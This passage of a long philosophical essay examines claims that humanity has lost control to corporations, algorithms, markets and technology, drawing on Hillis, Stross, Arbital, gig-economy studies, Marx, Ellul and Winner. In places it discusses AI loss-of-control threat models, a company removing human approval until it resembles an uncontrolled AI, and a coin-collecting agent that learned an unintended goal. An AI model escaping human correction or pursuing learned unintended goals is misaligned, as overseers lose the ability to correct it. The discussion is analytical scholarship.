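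Premise 2 has the same weakness. No single voter chooses the result of an election, but few people would say that elections therefore escape human control. To show that an organisation has escaped, one would have to show that its members, its owners and the public can't change its course even when they act together. Hillis doesn't go that far. He grants that people have some influence over the goals of these organisations, and describes a balance of power in which technology has done more to help very large companies coordinate than to help individuals influence them. He recommends that people learn to control companies now, as an easier exercise than writing laws for hypothetical robots, which suggests he thinks companies can still be controlled.

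The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that nothing in principle makes the goals of large organisations conflict with human ones. Since industrialisation, she said, people have on average become healthier and had fewer accidents. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that companies and states have mostly done harm. But it doesn't show that people control these organisations, which could benefit people even if nobody were able to change what they do.

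### Dyson and the LessWrong series

In *Childhood's End*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) gives a different reason for thinking that "no one is at the controls". Programmers once controlled machines by writing their instructions, but then machines began supplying instructions to other machines. Dyson writes that if enough drivers follow a live map, the map controls the traffic, and there is no central model of the traffic except the traffic itself.

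Dyson explains this by the difference between digital and analog computing. A digital computer carries out coded steps on strings of bits. An analog computer works with continuous quantities such as voltages, and its behaviour depends on how its parts connect rather than on a program. Dyson thinks the new hybrid organisations, though they consist of digital computers and their users, now operate as analog computers on a global scale. If he is right, someone could read all their code without finding an instruction that explains their behaviour.

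That would explain why they are hard to predict, but the owners of the map can still change its routes, and a city can close a road. Dyson says that the "new gatekeepers" rule a growing sector of the world by controlling the flow of information, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no one is at the controls. His book *Analogia* (2020) places the same idea within four epochs of technology. Brain Pickings (2021) explains that people adjusting to the fourth can learn from the first, when humans were surrounded by other minds. Tom Chivers, reviewing the book in The Spectator, found it compelling and oddly beautiful but thought it never quite achieved its aim.

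A series of posts on the forum LessWrong, *How Humanity Lost Control and Humans Lost Liberty*, began in November 2021 and takes "Analogia", its name for the present world, from Dyson. It combines his ideas and Hillis's with Aldous Huxley's warnings about overpopulation and over-organisation. It states more bluntly than Dyson or Hillis that superintelligences exist and that their interests conflict with humanity's, but it claims only that humans have lost "much meaningful control" over them, not all control. In a comment, its author recommends spreading power and property away from machines and large organisations and towards as many people as possible, which would require somebody to still have enough control to do it.

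This more modest conclusion is easier to defend than premise 6. It describes a condition that comes in degrees, and it falls well short of the official definition of loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. A critic can accept it and still say that the loss of control we should fear has not happened yet.

### Stross and Runciman

The novelist Charles Stross made a simpler argument for a similar view. In a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), he called companies "very old, very slow AIs". He dated their development to between 1553 and 1844, the year in which a British Act allowed people to register a company as a separate legal person. He compared them with Bostrom's paperclip machine. Tesla makes electric cars and other companies make beer, but he argued that they all need revenue as mammals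 need air, so they converge on the same instrumental goal. They can also replace their staff and remove a chief executive who damages the business.

His longest example is the car. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers form what he calls a paperclip-maximising ecosystem, and car accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect. He admits that regulation has helped, since few cars in the 1950s came with seat belts as standard. But regulators often come from the industry they are supposed to control, or act too late. The EU's rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites could already track visitors in other ways.

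Hillis thinks companies are hard to control because they are so complicated, and that their goals emerge from this complexity. Stross instead blames a goal so simple that every company shares it. They also disagree about computers. Companies, which Stross calls slow AIs, ran on human employees alone for their first century and a half, and automation is only now speeding them up. He dismisses the idea of a coming singularity, the moment when self-improving AI surpasses humans, and sees little evidence that human-like AI is on its way. He concedes that companies serve the desires of "whoever is currently in the driver's seat". If someone does control them, the complaint may be about owners' power over other people rather than about machines.

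Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk with approval and added that another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, holds the same view of companies. On this view, technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally control. That may be true of some of them, but it wouldn't show that their fear of AI is mistaken.

The political theorist David Runciman puts states alongside companies in *The Handover* (2023), subtitled *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. Gopnik, who found his argument convincing, had already described it in the discussion after Hillis's talk. She said that Runciman traces these artificial agents to industrialisation, whereas Hillis stresses what information technology has since done for them. The word "gave" in the subtitle describes a transfer that people made, while Hillis describes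 goals that emerge without anyone choosing them. Such a transfer is not an escape, even if people regret it and cannot reverse it.

### Is a company more capable than its best people?

Premise 1 is plainly true if it means only that companies can build airliners and individuals can't. Calling companies "superintelligences" is a much stronger claim. AISafety.info, an educational site, compares companies with Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. One thinks as humans do but much faster, a collective kind joins many lesser minds together, and a third thinks better than humans can. Companies come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves even that term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any existing group.

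Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes the case against the comparison in most detail. Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. The main differences are these:

| | A company of people | The superintelligence its critics compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Human speed, since hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster | Could think and act before people or companies can react |
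| Quality of thought | Far above any individual on work that many people can share, but close to its best member on work they can't | Above everyone, with strategies no human has imagined |
| Copying | Must hire people, who then have to explain things to one another | Could run more copies of itself, which would cooperate perfectly |
| Dependence on people | Consists of people, who have interests of their own | Could come to need nobody |

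Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft, and that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would probably have lost to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves online.

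A second, more exact test is whether companies are instrumentally efficient. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient if humans can't expect to think of a better strategy for its goals than the one it selects. Companies fail this test whenever an employee or a journalist can see a better plan than the board's. Their predictions aren't reliably better than everyone else's either. A large company's share price is hard to beat as a forecast, but the market sets that price, and it often falls after the company does something stupid.

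A company's dependence on people limits its aims as well as its abilities. An executive may turn down a profitable crime, such as having a rival's chief executive murdered, because he would risk prison while most of the profit would go to people who took none of the risk. Tobacco companies have behaved terribly, but as Arbital points out, their staff would still balk at being turned into paperclips. Companies also face governments and other companies of similar ability, so none can ignore the rest.

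These points defeat the claim that companies are superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, but they don't prove that companies are under control. Wiener's bottle factory showed that a thing can be out of control without being clever. Calling companies superintelligent also suggested that the loss of control is permanent, since nobody could outwit a superintelligence. With companies the loss doesn't seem permanent, because Stross himself says that the lifespan of a typical company in the S&P 500 share index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20.

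### When the staff are machines

The Go example has been weaker since 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by the Google subsidiary DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Without the machine, DeepMind could not have done this by pooling its employees. Hillis's claim was about people and machines together, so a comparison with a company of people alone only partly addresses it. An older LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, also counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. The post was a reply to Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, who thought organisations' abilities were too narrow for them to count as intelligences. AlphaGo doesn't refute his view, since it could only play Go, but later systems can do many kinds of office work.

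Every limit in the table except the one on quality comes directly from human staff, and companies are now automating some of the work those staff do. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) extended this trend to companies that automate their managers and investors as well as their workers, until no humans are involved. Its author admitted that he had probably gone too far, but the first part of the process is under way in some firms. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

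Software workers of this kind can work faster than people, and a company can run more copies of them as long as it can pay for the computing power. They don't resign, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them. So the reply works against three of the four limits. But the figure is Anthropic's own count, Anthropic sells the tool, and the figure covers only one kind of work. Programming can also be divided among many workers, and companies already outperformed individuals at work of that sort. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, or whether a machine could make the strategic decisions that companies tend to make poorly.

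The reply also has a problem. As long as people approve the important decisions, the company can move no faster than they do, and they can refuse. If it stops asking them, it gains speed but loses the people who might have corrected it. Such a company would have the abilities Hillis's argument requires, but would also be very close to the uncontrolled AI system Bostrom expects in the future. Defenders of the present-tense reading can't use such a company as evidence that control has already gone until someone shows that one exists.

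## The view that some people already dominate others through machines

Stross conceded that companies serve whoever controls them, and another group of writers focuses on the people in control. They agree that people are already dominated through machines, but hold that the dominators are human. Owners and managers use software to direct other people more closely than any supervisor could. On this view, some people have gained control over others, rather than humanity losing control to machines. Wiener thought this would be the real danger of a governing machine.

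Delivery and taxi apps are a good test of this view because their workers rarely deal with anyone at the company, so if a machine can be a boss, it should be possible to find one there.

### A delivery rider and his app

A rider delivers restaurant meals by bicycle for a company that classes him as an independent contractor. He logs on when he likes, and on an ordinary day nobody at the company speaks to him. The app offers him deliveries, each at a price, and when he accepts one, it gives him a route and a time. Customers rate him afterwards. If his ratings fall too low, or he turns down too many offers, the company may "deactivate" his account, which amounts to dismissal.

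Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, argue that the company dominates workers like him. They follow Pettit's later wording and refer to uncontrolled power instead of arbitrary power. They call domination *algorithmic* when an algorithm directly determines, wholly or in part, how such a power operates. "Directly" means that instructions can reach the worker without a human interpreting or approving them, though people may oversee the system and step in. The definition does not specify who holds the power.

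Interference includes making an option worse, as well as forbidding it. Suppose the rider can take every job, go home, or stay out and turn down the long trips. If turning down jobs can lead the company to review his account, the company has made the third option worse without giving him a say. He may still choose it, but in Pettit's notation, his options have changed from X, Y and Z to X, Y and Z-minus.

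In an ordinary firm, managers control what workers know, decide who does which task and how, and judge the results. Muldoon and Raekstad review the studies of app work and conclude that app companies hold all three powers, often to a greater degree than human managers do.

The apps record every part of the job but give workers little information. In one of the earliest studies, from 2016, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark found that Uber showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so drivers had to accept or refuse a trip without knowing how long it was. Workers swap guesses on WhatsApp and Facebook about the best places and times to work, while the company has data analysts and everybody's records.

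The companies exercise their power over tasks largely through pay. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm changes the price of jobs from moment to moment. In some countries this has replaced hourly pay and even fixed rates per job. It lets a company attract riders when it expects to be busy while paying them only for deliveries, not for time spent waiting. The company can also adjust prices based on a rider's past behaviour. The prices depend on forecasts of demand, which are often wrong.

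A 2015 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues found that drivers whose rating fell below 4.7 feared losing their jobs. One said that "you are at the mercy of random people". Muldoon and Raekstad add that algorithms have deleted workers' accounts without warning, and that the workers had no right to contest this.

This is good evidence that the company can interfere. To apply Pettit's formula, we also need to know which choices its power covers. The company has a great deal of power over which jobs the rider does and what he earns, less over when he works, and hardly any over the rest of his life. Workers in these studies said they liked being able to log on when it suited them. Shaf Hussain, a London food courier quoted in Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), says that the gig economy offers "zero rights and zero protection", but he doubts he could ever work for someone again, because he now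 has no human boss. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) contrasts the promise of entrepreneurship that draws people to this work with their actual experience, which is often nothing like it. Hussain's independence is real, but the company can reduce its value by paying badly for the hours he prefers.

Most of this evidence is workers' own accounts from 2015 to 2020, much of it from taxi drivers, and apps change quickly. It shows convincingly that workers couldn't see or influence the rules. It shows less about how often companies use their power harshly, but the neorepublican argument doesn't depend on that. *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* (van Doorn, 2024) reports that most scholars of such work believe the companies have too much power because algorithms let them control a workforce on a large scale.

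### Who holds the power, and what leaving would cost

Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the owners and managers hold the power, acting together as a group agent. Firms have always delegated this power to individual managers, while app companies delegate it to software and a few human overseers. Customers also have some of it, since their ratings can get a rider fired, but only because the company decided how the ratings would be used.

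Muldoon and Raekstad use worker-owned cooperatives to show that the software itself isn't to blame. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives, has its own software, which takes orders, uses location data to match them with couriers, and calculates routes and delivery times, much as a commercial app does. But the members of a cooperative can decide together how fast deliveries should be and what the software should prioritize when it assigns jobs. Riders who take instructions from this software have no master if the members really do make these decisions together.

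This is the best argument that the rider's problem is the company and not the algorithm. But it shows only what is possible, since Muldoon and Raekstad cite no study of how CoopCycle's couriers fare. They admit that a cooperative's managers could come to dominate members who don't use their votes, and that competition might force cooperatives to copy their rivals. The pressure of competition suggests that the owners may not be entirely free either.

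The rider has few ways to contest what the company does. If he thinks a payment is wrong, he can write to the company, but the first reply is often a template or an automated FAQ. Callum Cant, in a book about riding for Deliveroo, observes that riders have no supervisor to make the usual compromises. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that workers are under a greater *degree* of domination because they have fewer ways to contest decisions, and that the company also exercises its power more *severely* because no manager is there to soften an order. A promise to treat riders better wouldn't reduce the domination, since the company would keep the power and could break the promise.

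A law that riders could enforce would reduce this domination. In June 2025 the International Labour Organization, which has 187 member states, agreed to set binding standards for platform work. Shohbit S notes in *Platform Power and the Future of Work* that most of the text still had to be negotiated.

The rider can log off at any moment without giving notice, but how much he loses by leaving depends on what else he can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neorepublican Frank Lovett argued in 2010 that someone who can easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on their current one for the employer to dominate them.

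Varoufakis's *Technofeudalism* (2023) illustrates this with the story of Thomas Peel, who sailed from England to Western Australia in 1829 with 350 workers, tools, seeds and £50,000 to found a farming colony. Soon after they arrived, the workers left him because they could get land nearby and work for themselves. Peel still had the money and equipment that would have made him a master in England, where workers without land had to take a wage or starve.

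Many riders are in the position of the English labourers. Muldoon and Raekstad say that platform workers usually come from migrant and other marginalised communities with less access to secure jobs. A researcher interviewed in The Irish Times' *Think what's going on in the gig economy has nothing to do with you? Think again* (2023) says this work is currently "the only source of survival" for some couriers. A student who rides for two apps and could live with his parents is in a different position.

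Pettit and another republican, Robert Taylor, think workers can have considerable control over their work if markets are competitive or everyone has a basic income. Muldoon and Raekstad reply that Pettit disagrees with them about how the economy works, not about what freedom is. That seems right, and it means the same app can dominate one rider much more than another. They add that a rival app with slightly better pay wouldn't free anyone, because it would have the same kind of power. But riders who could credibly threaten to switch would have at least some check on both companies. Muldoon and Raekstad may therefore understate what competition could do for riders who have a real choice.

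### Algo-bosses and their owners

Varoufakis's algo-bosses generate their own standards of efficiency. The Encyclopedia treats them as a possible case of mastery without a master, since there may be no dominator if no person chose those standards.

Neorepublicans usually answer, as the Encyclopedia does, that people dominate others *through* systems. Muldoon and Raekstad extend this to firms that might one day need little or no human intervention. They say that even there, the bosses chose to install the system and choose to keep it running.

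Varoufakis mostly agrees with them. In *The big idea* (2023), he describes Amazon as a town where "Jeff" owns everything, including the air. Jeff's algorithm decides what each visitor sees, and an "algo-sheriff" polices the traders and collects his fees. In Wired's *Welcome to the age of technofeudalism* (2024), Varoufakis calls the warehouse workers "cloud proles", the sellers "vassal capitalists" and the users "cloud serfs". These names make sense only if there is also a lord. He makes this explicit in *Technofeudalism*, where he writes that machines have enormous power over what people do "on behalf of a tiny band of flesh-and-blood humans".

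But in the next sentence he calls this a kind of singularity, in which something "we" invented becomes independent of us and more powerful than we are. His example is Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Users train it by telling it what they like, and it trains them by choosing what to recommend, until they can no longer understand or control the process. He also says the process is very profitable for its owner. The two sentences are consistent if "we" means the users, because they have lost control of the machine and its owner hasn't.

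The same is true when software sets the standards itself. An owner who uses a program to reduce the cost of each parcel may not know how fast Aleah, the warehouse worker, will have to work on a given day. But he chose the aim, and as long as he can change it or override the result, he exercises his power over her through the algo-boss.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination because no person makes each decision. They argue that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and make decisions that don't depend on whether someone is hungry or in a bad mood. Hussain's relief at having no human boss fits this argument. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over those who use the algorithm, or it may simply pass on the will of its makers.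 Riders have no such influence over a delivery company.

### Social media and citizens' speech

Many people who want to take part in politics depend on a company for an audience, just as riders depend on one for their income. In *Digital Domination*, Aytac (2022) argues that companies such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube dominate citizens in two ways.

One example is content moderation. The companies can remove posts and suspend accounts under rules, such as those against hate speech, that leave them a lot of room for interpretation. In 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a non-profit in Boston, after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. Aytac argues that this power is dominating because citizens don't control it, whether or not any particular decision is right. Facebook has set up an oversight board that can reverse its decisions, but the board exists only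 as long as Facebook's executives allow it. The companies clearly have this power, since they publish the rules under which they use it.

People are free to leave a platform, but anyone who leaves alone leaves their audience behind, and a platform is worth more to each user the more people use it. Aytac therefore thinks that consenting to a platform's terms means little. He accepts that social media gave many people a voice they never had before, but replies that a loan also gives the borrower new options and can still put the borrower in the lender's power.

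The other way is through ranking, which determines who hears what. Aytac says that citizens can engage with opponents by exchanging reasons, by fighting them without compromise, or by doing some of both. An algorithm designed to keep people on the site tends to show them outrage and the views of people like themselves, which makes reasoned exchange slower and more unpleasant. An algorithm that made everyone debate politely would also dominate them, because citizens sometimes have good reason to be uncompromising, for instance about racism.

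The evidence for this second power is weaker. Aytac cites research that found echo chambers on social media and a laboratory experiment in which algorithms based on people's past preferences polarised their opinions. But he also cites a study which found that users' own choices did more than algorithms did to limit their exposure to opposing views, and another which concluded that the fear of echo chambers was overstated. He accepts that the effect may be limited to some users. The size of the effect matters to his argument even though neorepublicans count a mere capacity to interfere as domination, because a company can interfere through its ranking only if the ranking affects what people can do.

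Aytac calls this *quasi-public* domination, because private companies have power over people in their role as citizens. The usual remedy for private power is for citizens to make the state restrain it. Quasi-public domination threatens this remedy because citizens need to organise and protest to make the state act, and they now do much of this on the companies' own platforms. Laws also tend to lag behind the technology and leave companies to interpret vague terms. Aytac thinks users and social movements will have to pressure the companies directly or build alternatives to them.

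### Public services and advertising

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) argues that AI systems in health care, finance, the courts and public administration dominate citizens. These institutions secure basic liberties, by which Maas means what people need to function as equals in their society. A system that wrongly denies someone treatment, for example, may keep them from finding work. It is also harder to do without a hospital or a court than without social media. When nobody can explain how a system reached such a decision, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for it.

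Better explanations wouldn't solve this, according to Maas. A dictator who explained when and why he would interfere with his subjects would still be a dictator. Inviting citizens to help design the systems isn't enough either, because the developers can ignore what citizens say. Citizens need "participation teeth", meaning laws that force developers and the institutions that use AI to take their views into account. Maas blames the lack of such laws on an "innovation-friendly" approach to regulation, which social and economic structures make possible.

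Maas concludes that *all* citizens of modern digital societies are dominated, which is more than the argument supports. The argument is conceptual and includes no data on how many decisions AI systems make in courts or hospitals, or on how often people try to overturn them and fail. Where a doctor can ignore the system's advice and a patient can appeal, there is some check on the power, though its effectiveness will vary between countries and services. Maas sometimes says that the AI holds the power and sometimes includes the people who develop and use it. On Pettit's theory, which Maas follows, only those people could be the dominators, unless the AI is itself an agent.

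Hamilton's examples are advertising and social media feeds. A man who wants to surprise his partner with an engagement ring shops for it in a private browser window, so that advertisements for rings don't appear on their other devices. He changes what he does before the advertisers have done anything to him, like a slave who tries to guess his master's wishes. Hamilton also claims that algorithms can shape what people think and give executives and foreign parties influence over elections. States struggle to hold the companies accountable because they operate across borders and change their products quickly.

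The man with the ring is weak evidence for domination. He has to work around a system he can't control, but opening a private window takes him almost no effort. A power to shape people's thoughts or swing elections would be far more serious, but establishing it would require evidence that the algorithms have such effects. Hamilton's point about borders is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the advertisements are. If no state can hold a company accountable, its power is uncontrolled, however the company uses it.

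### The people behind the machines

These writers object on political grounds that talk of machines in charge hides the people who really are in charge. The former Spanish minister Alberto Garzón (2026) says in *Have we lost control over AI?* that AI is a product with owners, and that a minority has always controlled it while everyone else is at that minority's mercy. An AI system can act only because people gave it infrastructure, permissions and objectives, a point he credits to the writer Richard Seymour. He thinks engineers who warn that AI may kill everyone are sincere. But such warnings also signal to investors how powerful the product is, and AI companies' share prices have soared since the warnings began.

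Others make similar points without his socialism. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, also from September, Stanger (2026) says that a few private firms are in effect writing a new constitution for American life without asking citizens. In *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) distrust the elites who steer AI but insist that the technology can be separated from the people who profit from it and put to good use. Varoufakis complains that stories about conscious machines leave people exposed to a real threat by making them fear one that doesn't exist.

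The objection is right about the delivery rider. If he believes that "the algorithm" cut his pay, he has nobody to argue with, and that suits the company. Once he knows that managers chose the pricing system and could change it tomorrow, he can organise against them or ask for a law.

But the objection often confuses the owners' responsibility for what a machine does with their control over it. Garzón writes that all of an AI's internal objectives are "programmed in advance", but nobody programmed the coin-collecting agent's mistake, which it learned in training. He also allows that unforeseen behaviour may arise, and says that whoever deployed the system without controls is still responsible for it. He may well be right about responsibility, but a haulier who never has his brakes checked can't stop his lorry when it runs away down a hill, even though he is responsible for it.

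Owners who can't predict a system may still be able to correct it. A delivery company can change its forecasts when they are wrong, so it keeps its power over riders, who have to put up with its mistakes as well as its wishes. Wiener's factory owner is worse off because he learns too late that he should have stopped the machine.

The situation is different if the owners can't correct the system at all. Muldoon and Raekstad mention Gwilym David Blunt's imaginary legislator, who sets up a series of automata to rule over people and dies soon afterwards. They count this as algorithmic domination, though they leave open whether only agents can dominate. Their answer about automated firms, that the bosses choose to keep the system running, doesn't work here because the legislator is dead. He is to blame, but his subjects can't petition him or overthrow him. Petitioning or overthrowing a living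 owner wouldn't help them either if the owner couldn't change or stop the system. Garzón's remedy, limiting the power of those who control AI, might have prevented such a regime, but it wouldn't help people who already live under one.

The delivery app and the other systems these writers discuss aren't such regimes, since their owners can still change them. Models with published weights come somewhat closer, because the power to stop one has passed from a single company to many people, and someone harmed by a copy may never find out which of them was running it.

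## The view that technology and markets dominate without a master

Some writers argue that a technical or economic order rules everyone, including the owners of the machines, and that nobody directs it. They therefore think it isn't enough to identify the people behind the machines. A delivery company's managers, for example, could change its pay system, but if its rivals kept theirs and could deliver more cheaply, the company might not survive. Karl Marx found this order in the market, Jacques Ellul in the pursuit of efficiency, and Langdon Winner in large technical systems that people have stopped steering.

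### Marx on machines and markets

Marx thought that factory machinery adds to the owner's power over workers, though he can sound as though he thought the machines themselves were the masters. In *Capital Volume One* (1867, *Das Kapital* in German), he writes that a craftsman makes use of a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". The engine sets the pace and the worker has to fit his movements to it. Since the work needs little skill, the owner can replace one worker with another without stopping the machine. Marx quotes employers who reminded their workers that anyone could learn the job in six months. The skill and strength that make the factory productive now lie in the machinery, which belongs to the owner.

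This machine has an owner, and Marx distinguishes machinery from capital's use of it. He thinks the workers who smashed looms in the early nineteenth century had not yet learned to make this distinction. So far he agrees with the writers who blame the people behind the machines, but he thinks the owner has much less choice than they suppose.

Marx shows why with an example. Every firm in a trade makes 12 articles a day and sells them for a shilling (12 pence) each. One owner finds a way to make 24 a day. To sell twice as many, he has to cut his price, so he charges tenpence. His rivals have to copy him, and once they all have, the price falls to ninepence, which is what the article is now worth in Marx's theory.

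| | Articles a day | Price | Sales | Materials | Wages | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm before the change | 12 | 12 pence | 12 shillings | 6 shillings | 5 shillings | 1 shilling |
| The first firm to change | 24 | 10 pence | 20 shillings | 12 shillings | 5 shillings | 3 shillings |
| Every firm after the change | 24 | 9 pence | 18 shillings | 12 shillings | 5 shillings | 1 shilling |
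| A firm that still refuses | 12 | 9 pence | 9 shillings | 6 shillings | 5 shillings | a loss of 2 shillings |

Marx doesn't work out the last two rows, but they follow from his figures. The first firm's extra profit disappears, and every owner is back where he started, except that he can't give up the new method. An owner who refuses to adopt it loses 2 shillings a day, whatever his reasons. (Marx adds that owners as a class can eventually gain if the cheaper goods are ones workers live on, because wages can then fall.) Most economists now reject the theory of value behind these sums, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a firm loses money under any theory if the price falls below its costs and stays there.

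The political theorist William Clare Roberts made this mechanism part of a theory of freedom. In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), he reads Marx as a radical republican who cared about economic inequality mainly because domination causes it and feeds on it. Other radicals of the time saw the capitalist as a monopolist and the government as his enforcer. Roberts says in *Dismantling Domination*, an interview with Polychroniou, that Marx saw something new: capitalists depend on the market just as workers do and must "act as they do or be replaced". Everyone's livelihood depends on many other people's decisions, which nobody can predict or control.

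According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roberts finds in Marx an analogy between the market and a slave owner. Like a slave, a producer can't act on his own view of what is best. He may think his talents would be better spent on something else, but he has to make what is most profitable or competitors will drive him out. He can't effectively object either. He can bring out a better or cheaper product, but he is then still competing in the market and putting the same pressure on everyone else.

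The English hand-loom weavers are Marx's bleakest example. Machine spinning at first made yarn so cheap and plentiful that weavers earned more, and people kept joining the trade until it had 800,000 weavers. Then the power loom undercut them. The trade took several decades to disappear, and many weavers starved or tried to support a family on twopence-halfpenny a day. Nobody planned the boom or the collapse, and a weaver who owned his loom and chose his own hours could still be ruined.

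A factory worker is under pressure from both the market and an employer. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* therefore examines the market's impersonal domination separately from the capitalist class's domination of workers. Mau (2023) takes the title of *Capitalism's Mute Compulsion* from a phrase of Marx's that connects the two. Marx wrote that employers seldom need violence once capitalism is established, because the "mute compulsion of economic relations" brings workers to them.

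But that compulsion depends on more than the market. In *Marx's Inferno: What William Clare Roberts Gets Right and Wrong About Capital*, Burgis reads Marx as saying that markets lead to capitalism only where there is also a workforce that owns no property and is willing to sell its labour. If so, it is too simple to say that "the market" rules people, because how strongly it constrains them depends on who owns what, and that depends on laws, which people can change.

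### Ellul and Winner on technology

Unlike Marx's mechanism, Ellul's does not require firms that compete for profit. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods that people have worked out rationally for efficiency, including filing systems and propaganda as well as engines.

Ellul thought that the choice between methods becomes automatic once one of them is measurably better. When surgeons learn to perform a previously impossible operation, nobody really decides whether medicine should include it. He also called technique self-augmenting, because each new method makes others possible and creates problems that only further methods can solve. Cars, for instance, need roads, and then traffic lights, driving tests and breathalysers. Thousands of people contribute, each solving a particular problem, and nobody decides that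 technique as a whole should grow. Ellul held that this growth can't be reversed within a given civilisation.

He therefore offers less hope than Marx. If the workers took over the factory, they would presumably still want the better machine, and so would a central planner.

Marx's history of the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, is a useful check on Ellul's view. According to one account, the mayor of Danzig was so afraid the loom would put people out of work that he had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Leiden banned it after weavers rioted, and Cologne banned it in 1676. An imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany, and Hamburg's senate had it burned in public. But Holland had allowed it, with conditions, in 1661, and Saxony openly allowed it in 1765.

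Governments did hold back a more efficient machine, in Saxony for about 80 years, at least officially. That is hard to reconcile with automatic choice. Ellul could reply that the loom was eventually adopted, but if any refusal counts as a delay, it is hard to see what evidence could count against him. An explanation closer to Marx's is that the loom spread through competition, since a town that kept its ban while its neighbours wove ribbons cheaply would probably have lost the trade.

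Winner, an American political theorist, took up Ellul's theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and described what he called reverse adaptation, in which people alter their ends to suit the means they already have instead of choosing means to suit their ends. Suppose a school adopts multiple-choice tests because a machine can mark them cheaply. Teachers begin to prepare pupils for these tests and parents compare schools by the scores, until a good education comes to mean one that produces high scores, though nobody decided that it should. Winner thought the same happens on a large scale when the organisations that run big technical systems influence their markets, their regulators and the public's wants, so that society comes to ask for whatever the systems can supply.

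Market pressure affects control differently, because an owner forced to adopt a machine still knows what he wanted. The school may no longer know what it wanted, and it might even appear to be fully in control because it gets what it now wants.

Winner doubted that losing control of technology was inevitable. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he called technological determinism much too strong an idea and preferred to speak of "technological somnambulism". People sleepwalk into new ways of life because they think of technologies as mere tools and don't ask what else will change. On his account, people have lost control largely because they aren't paying attention, and they might regain it if they were. He disagrees here with Ellul, or at least with Ellul's bleaker statements.

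### Does domination need a dominator?

Even if all this is true, it may show only that people are constrained. A drought constrains a farmer, but it dominates him only metaphorically.

Pettit and Lovett hold that "to be dominated is to have a master". The master must be a person or a group able to act together. Lovett imagines an island where a few slave owners repent and sail away. The people they enslaved may go hungry for years afterwards, but he says they are no longer dominated, because nobody has power over them.

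Neorepublicans accept that laws and markets matter. Their usual reply, which the political theorist Rafeeq Hasan calls the facilitation view, is that structures enable agents to dominate but don't themselves dominate anyone. On this view, the law of slavery gives the owner his power, but the owner is the one who dominates. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema 2025) explains that Pettit also thinks structures can make an unequal relationship seem natural. But if a powerful company manipulates a structure, Pettit counts this as domination by the company. Two merits of the facilitation view are that it separates domination from bad luck and directs each complaint to somebody who could answer it.

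The political theorist Alex Gourevitch found an objection in the writings of nineteenth-century American workers. A contributor to the *Journal of United Labor* complained that a few people owned the land and tools, so a worker could not produce anything "without giving himself a boss, or master". A woman looking for work in a town with twenty factories can refuse any one of the owners, so none of them is her master yet, but she can't refuse all twenty because she has to eat. No particular owner's power over her can explain why she isn't free to live without a master. Gourevitch calls this structural domination. Thomas Peel's labourers escaped it in Western Australia because they could get land of their own.

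Neorepublicans could say the woman has a master if the twenty owners had agreed to blacklist troublemakers, or if each owner could count on the others to join in without an agreement, which would make them what Lovett calls a latent team. But Gourevitch's argument doesn't need the owners to cooperate. The remaining reply is that the woman is merely vulnerable to domination until she takes a job, and is dominated only after that. That seems too late. If she has to pick a master by the end of the week, she already has something to complain about before she picks one, and unlike the farmer's drought, it results from arrangements that people made and could change.

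Hasan and the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke object for a different reason. They think domination is primarily about a person's standing under a society's laws, norms and customs, and only secondarily about choices. In one of Gädeke's examples, a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slave owner. For a few minutes, he has uncontrolled power over what the owner can do. But it would be odd to say that the robber dominates the owner when the law still treats the robber as property. Gädeke concludes that one person's power over another is domination only if the society's norms authorise it, and that such norms dominate people even when no individual does. For example, a woman might avoid every man who could control her and still live in a society that decides what she must do without listening to her.

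Hasan goes further, saying that individuals as such never dominate. He objects that the facilitation view makes a tyrant essentially the same as a bandit in an alley, since both have uncontrolled power over somebody's choices. Pettit could answer that the tyrant's power lasts longer and covers far more choices, which is only a difference of degree, but a very large one.

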